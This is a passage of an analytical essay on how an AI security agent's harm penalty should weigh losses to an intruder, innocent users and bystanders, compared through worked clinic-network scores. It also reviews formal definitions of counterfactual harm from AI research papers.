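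The sixth answer also depends on when the penalty applies. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues apply it only when the agent finishes its task, and they warn that an agent might avoid finishing to delay the penalty. For one version of their reward, they prove that the best policy still finishes if every step lowers the agent's total reward, finishing is possible, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. An agent that guards a network may never finish, so its designer would have to apply the penalty at fixed times, such as the end of each day.

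### What each design chooses

Each score below is the expected protection minus the weighted loss to the intruder. Doing nothing scores 0. The table includes equal protection, which has no special rule for attackers, for comparison. The reduced weight is 0.05 instead of the normal 10.

| Design | End the session | Lock the account | Wipe his machine | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal protection | 40 | −5 | −503 | Ends the session |
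| Full exclusion | 60 | 95 | 97 | Wipes the machine |
| Reduced weight (0.05) | 59.9 | 94.5 | 94 | Locks the account |
| Bounded exemption | 60 | 95 | −403 | Locks the account |

Under equal protection, the agent picks the weakest defence, which leaves a 40% chance that the patients lose everything. It also ranks locking the account below doing nothing, so if it couldn't end the session, it would let the intruder carry on. Under full exclusion, the agent makes the opposite mistake and destroys the intruder's photographs to gain 2 points.

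The reduced weight gets this case right at 0.05, and the agent would also lock the account at any other weight between 0.04 and 4.375. Below 0.04, the 50 extra points of harm that wiping does to the intruder count for less than the 2 points of protection it adds. Above 4.375, the 8 extra points of harm that locking does to him outweigh its 35 points of protection. A designer who needed only this result could choose any weight in that range without answering the six questions.

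Now suppose that closing the intruder's email account would not help stop the attack but would speed up an unrelated job. The speedup is worth 5 points to the agent, and the intruder would lose 20. Under full exclusion, his loss counts as 0, so the agent gains 5 points and closes the account. At a weight of 0.05, his loss counts as 1, so the agent gains 4 points and still closes it. Under the bounded exemption, his loss counts as 200, so the agent leaves the account alone.

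A designer could raise the reduced weight above 0.25, so that the agent would refuse this shortcut but still lock the account. That works for one intruder. If 18 intruders attack together, each from his own account, and the agent has to treat them all alike, their losses add up, and the agent locks the accounts only if the weight is at most about 0.24. No single weight then makes the agent both refuse the shortcut and lock the accounts. With 110 intruders, even the weight that stops the agent wiping a lone intruder's machine is too high for it to lock all 110 accounts. This is the same conflict as in Quong's case of the thousand attackers, but with far fewer attackers and much milder harms.

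The bounded exemption sets a separate ceiling for each intruder, so the agent locks 18 accounts as readily as one. Each intruder's email account keeps its full protection.

### A bystander on the same server

Now suppose the intruder is working from a rented server that he shares with a translator, who knows nothing about the attack. To lock him out, the agent has to block the whole server, and she would lose work worth 4 points. Wiping the server would also destroy files worth 30 points to her. Ending his session doesn't affect her.

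Her losses count at the full weight of 10 under every design. Under full exclusion, locking now scores 95 − 40 = 55 and wiping scores 97 − 300 = −203, so the agent ends the session, which still scores 60. It makes the same choice under the reduced weight and equal protection. Full exclusion spares the intruder's files here only because wiping them would also harm her.

Under the bounded exemption, the translator's presence also changes how much harm the intruder is liable to. Blocking the server adds 35 points of protection but does her 40 points of weighted harm, so ending the session becomes the necessary defence, and the intruder's exempt loss falls from 10 points to 2. If the agent blocked the server anyway, it would be penalised for her loss of 4 points and for 8 points of his, and would score −25. If her loss were only 3 points, blocking the server would score 65 and become the necessary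 defence again.

### Whether formal definitions of harm allow for liability

AI researchers have tried to define harm precisely enough for a program to calculate it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) begins with a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but doctors prefer the first, because anyone who dies after it would have died without it.

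To capture this preference, Richens and colleagues compare what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action, here giving no treatment. They count only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default, so the lives the second treatment saves don't cancel out the deaths it causes. By this measure, the first treatment does no harm, while the second kills 10% of patients who would have lived. The agent maximizes the person's utility minus λ times the harm, where λ is its harm aversion.

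In a model of the drug aripiprazole learned from clinical trials, choosing a dose lower than the most effective one could reduce the harm by 90% and lose only 2% of the benefit. The clinic example offers a similar choice, since locking the account gives up about 2% of the protection that wiping offers and spares the intruder 83% of the loss.

Richens and colleagues also prove that a designer can't always get the same caution from a reward based only on actions and their outcomes. Under fairly weak assumptions, for any such reward, some change in the environment would make the agent's best policy needlessly harmful, even if the agent retrains. So if human raters trained the clinic's agent to avoid wiping machines, it might still do needless harm on a different network. The researchers prove that such a change exists, but not that it is likely.

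The definition has no term for liability, but the choice of default action could partly serve the same purpose. If Alice keeps golf clubs that she might have given to Bob, Richens and colleagues treat keeping them as the default, so she hasn't harmed him. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for them, the default is that she hands them over. The default depends on what Alice owes Bob. A designer could likewise make locking the account the default during an attack. Locking would then do the intruder no harm, and wiping would do him 50 points of harm, the same amount that the bounded exemption counts. Richens and colleagues don't propose this use, and it works only if each person can have a different default. If locking were also the default for the night nurse who shares the account, the definition would count no harm to her when the agent shut her out.

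Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. On their definition, an act harms someone if it leaves him below that level and if choosing it over some alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one. The level can reflect what people may reasonably expect. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

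*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) extends this to measure the amount of harm, and its model for several people gives each person a separate default, which makes liability easier to include. Suppose the intruder's ordinary level is 100. The designer could lower his default to 90 during the attack and leave the nurse's at 100. Locking the account would then lower him to 90, which counts as no harm, while wiping his machine would lower him to 40, which counts as 50 points of harm.

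Both translations compare only the intruder's total loss, so they can miss unrelated harm. If ending his session took 2 points from him, the agent could also take something unrelated worth 8 points to him, and he would still be at 90. To prevent this, the designer would have to judge each action separately. Richens and colleagues' version for reinforcement learning nearly does this. It compares every step with a default that can vary with the situation, so the default could be to lock the account during the attack and to leave the intruder alone afterwards. But it compares only the reward from the step itself, so it could miss a loss that appears the next morning.

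Beckers and colleagues do allow one kind of justification, which is that the harm spared the same person a worse one. In their example, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, because otherwise it would have hit a stationary car and injured him more severely. They conclude that the car harmed Bob but didn't "strictly" harm him. Likewise, the agent wouldn't strictly harm the intruder if it locked the account to prevent an administrator from wiping the intruder's machine. But because this condition compares two outcomes for the same person, it can't justify harming the intruder to save the patients, which is what liability is supposed to do.

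Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and let him steer. If the model includes that option, the harm becomes strict. The result therefore depends on which options the modeller lists. Similarly, a designer can change which defence counts as necessary by leaving out the command that locks accounts.

One of their examples comes close to defensive harm. Two camps stand side by side, one holding refugees and the other holding rebels who are about to kill them, and a military drone has to decide whether to bomb a camp. The drone counts only the refugees' interests, which amounts to fully excluding the rebels. It bombs the wrong camp and kills refugees whom the rebels would have killed anyway. Beckers and colleagues want a definition of harm under which the drone still harmed the refugees, but they don't discuss whether bombing the right camp would have wronged the rebels. They point out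 that harm need not have a moral dimension, since natural events can cause it, and they leave a theory that combines harm with blame for future work.

They also disagree with Richens and colleagues about the two treatments. They compare each treatment with the other as well as with no treatment, and calculate that the first harms 16% of patients and the second 20%. They object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, and so would prefer treating nobody to giving the second treatment. This is true of a doctor who only tries to minimize harm. With the figures in their example, Richens and colleagues' agent, which also counts benefits, would choose the second treatment over none unless its harm aversion were above 3. The objection is stronger against a side-effect penalty with an inaction baseline and no other reward for rescuing people.

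*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also measures harm against a default. It defines an AI's harm gap as the utility the AI expects from a default decision minus the utility it expects from the decision it is considering. The paper shows that observers can study an AI's behaviour to estimate roughly how much harm it believes its decisions cause. A clinic might use this to test whether its agent believes that locking out a nurse is harmful. But the definition uses a single utility, so it can't separate the nurse's loss from the intruder's.

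*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) treats a causal definition with a default utility as a starting point for safety specifications, which designers would check against a model of the world. Such a specification could put a firm limit on harm. Liability would then matter even more, because a limit of 5 points for everyone would forbid the agent from locking the intruder's account, however much the patients stood to lose.

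### Problems with the bounded exemption

These definitions don't specify who should set an attacker's ceiling. Richens and colleagues leave the default to whoever applies their definition, and Beckers and colleagues say that reasonable people can disagree about it. The agent shouldn't set the ceiling, because its penalty falls by 10 points for each point of loss that becomes exempt. The clinic isn't impartial either, because the defence benefits the clinic and harms the intruder. Bolinger's argument for shared norms about signals of aggression also supports a shared ceiling, which a regulator could publish so that people know in advance what they risk.

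In the clinic example, the exact ceiling hardly matters, because the agent locks the account whether the ceiling is a quarter of the harm prevented or 24 times that harm. The ceiling matters more when the choice between defences is closer. If locking worked only 75% of the time, wiping would add 22 points of protection for 50 points of extra loss. Wiping would then be necessary with a ceiling of three times the harm prevented, but not with a ceiling of only twice that harm.

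Near such a limit, a tiny change in a probability can change what the agent does. If the ceiling stays at three times the harm prevented and locking works 80% of the time, wiping adds 17 points of protection, so the ceiling on the extra loss is 51. The extra loss is 50, so the whole loss is exempt, wiping scores 97, and the agent wipes the machine. If locking works 81% of the time, the ceiling is 48 and wiping counts as unnecessary. The score for wiping drops by 500 points to −403, and the agent locks the account. The agent is unlikely to know these probabilities to within one percentage point.

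Any rule that chooses between two defences has to switch from one to the other at some point, but the score doesn't have to jump there. The designer could exempt the extra loss up to its ceiling and count only the excess. At 81%, 2 points of the loss would count and wiping would score 77. At 82%, 5 points would count and it would score 47. In the original example, wiping would score −343, so the agent would still lock the account. But some of the harm from an unnecessary defence would then go uncounted, which internalists about liability would reject.

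The procedure also assumes that the agent can measure photographs, working hours and medical records on the same scale. It is safer to overestimate the intruder's losses than to underestimate them. If the agent overestimates them all tenfold, it still locks the account. If it underestimates them tenfold, wiping the machine seems to harm him only 5 points more than locking the account, which is below the ceiling of 6, so the agent wipes it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer a version of their reward that uses the worst case among a person's possible value functions, and a designer could use the largest plausible loss in the same way. An intruder could exploit this by exaggerating what he would lose, so the designer should base the estimates on typical losses of each kind and not on his claims.

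Beckers and colleagues doubt that adding up different people's harms is always right. They suggest a fixed extra penalty whenever a listed group suffers much more than the average person, and the list might include every group of up to five people. This would keep a policy's harm from falling entirely on one small neighbourhood. But a lone intruder would also count as a small group, and almost any successful defence harms him more than anyone else. The designer would have to remove his exempt losses before applying the extra penalty, or the penalty could stop the agent from defending the patients.

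Finally, the agent needs time to work all this out. One intruder and three defences require only two comparisons. If ten intruders are using ten accounts, and the agent can ignore, disconnect, lock or wipe each account, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or just over a million. The agent can't always consider the intruders separately, because stopping one may scare off another. Full exclusion requires a similar search for the most protective combination, but the bounded exemption also requires calculating each person's exempt loss.

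Working out who caused a loss can be even harder. Beckers and colleagues prove that the time needed to calculate harm under their definition is likely to grow exponentially with the number of variables in the model. They expect most practical models to be small enough for the calculation to be feasible, and they note that it is much easier if the agent checks only whether the person would have been better off without the act. Richens and colleagues reply that the definition can't be used with models like their aripiprazole model, in which the dose can take any value.

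A designer can reduce the agent's work by calculating the necessary defence for common attacks in advance. For an unfamiliar attack, the agent may have to act before it has compared every option. Because McMahan's method starts with the mildest defence, an agent that runs out of time will tend to choose one that is too weak. If the clinic's agent had no time for even one comparison, it would end the session, leaving a 40% chance of losing the records.
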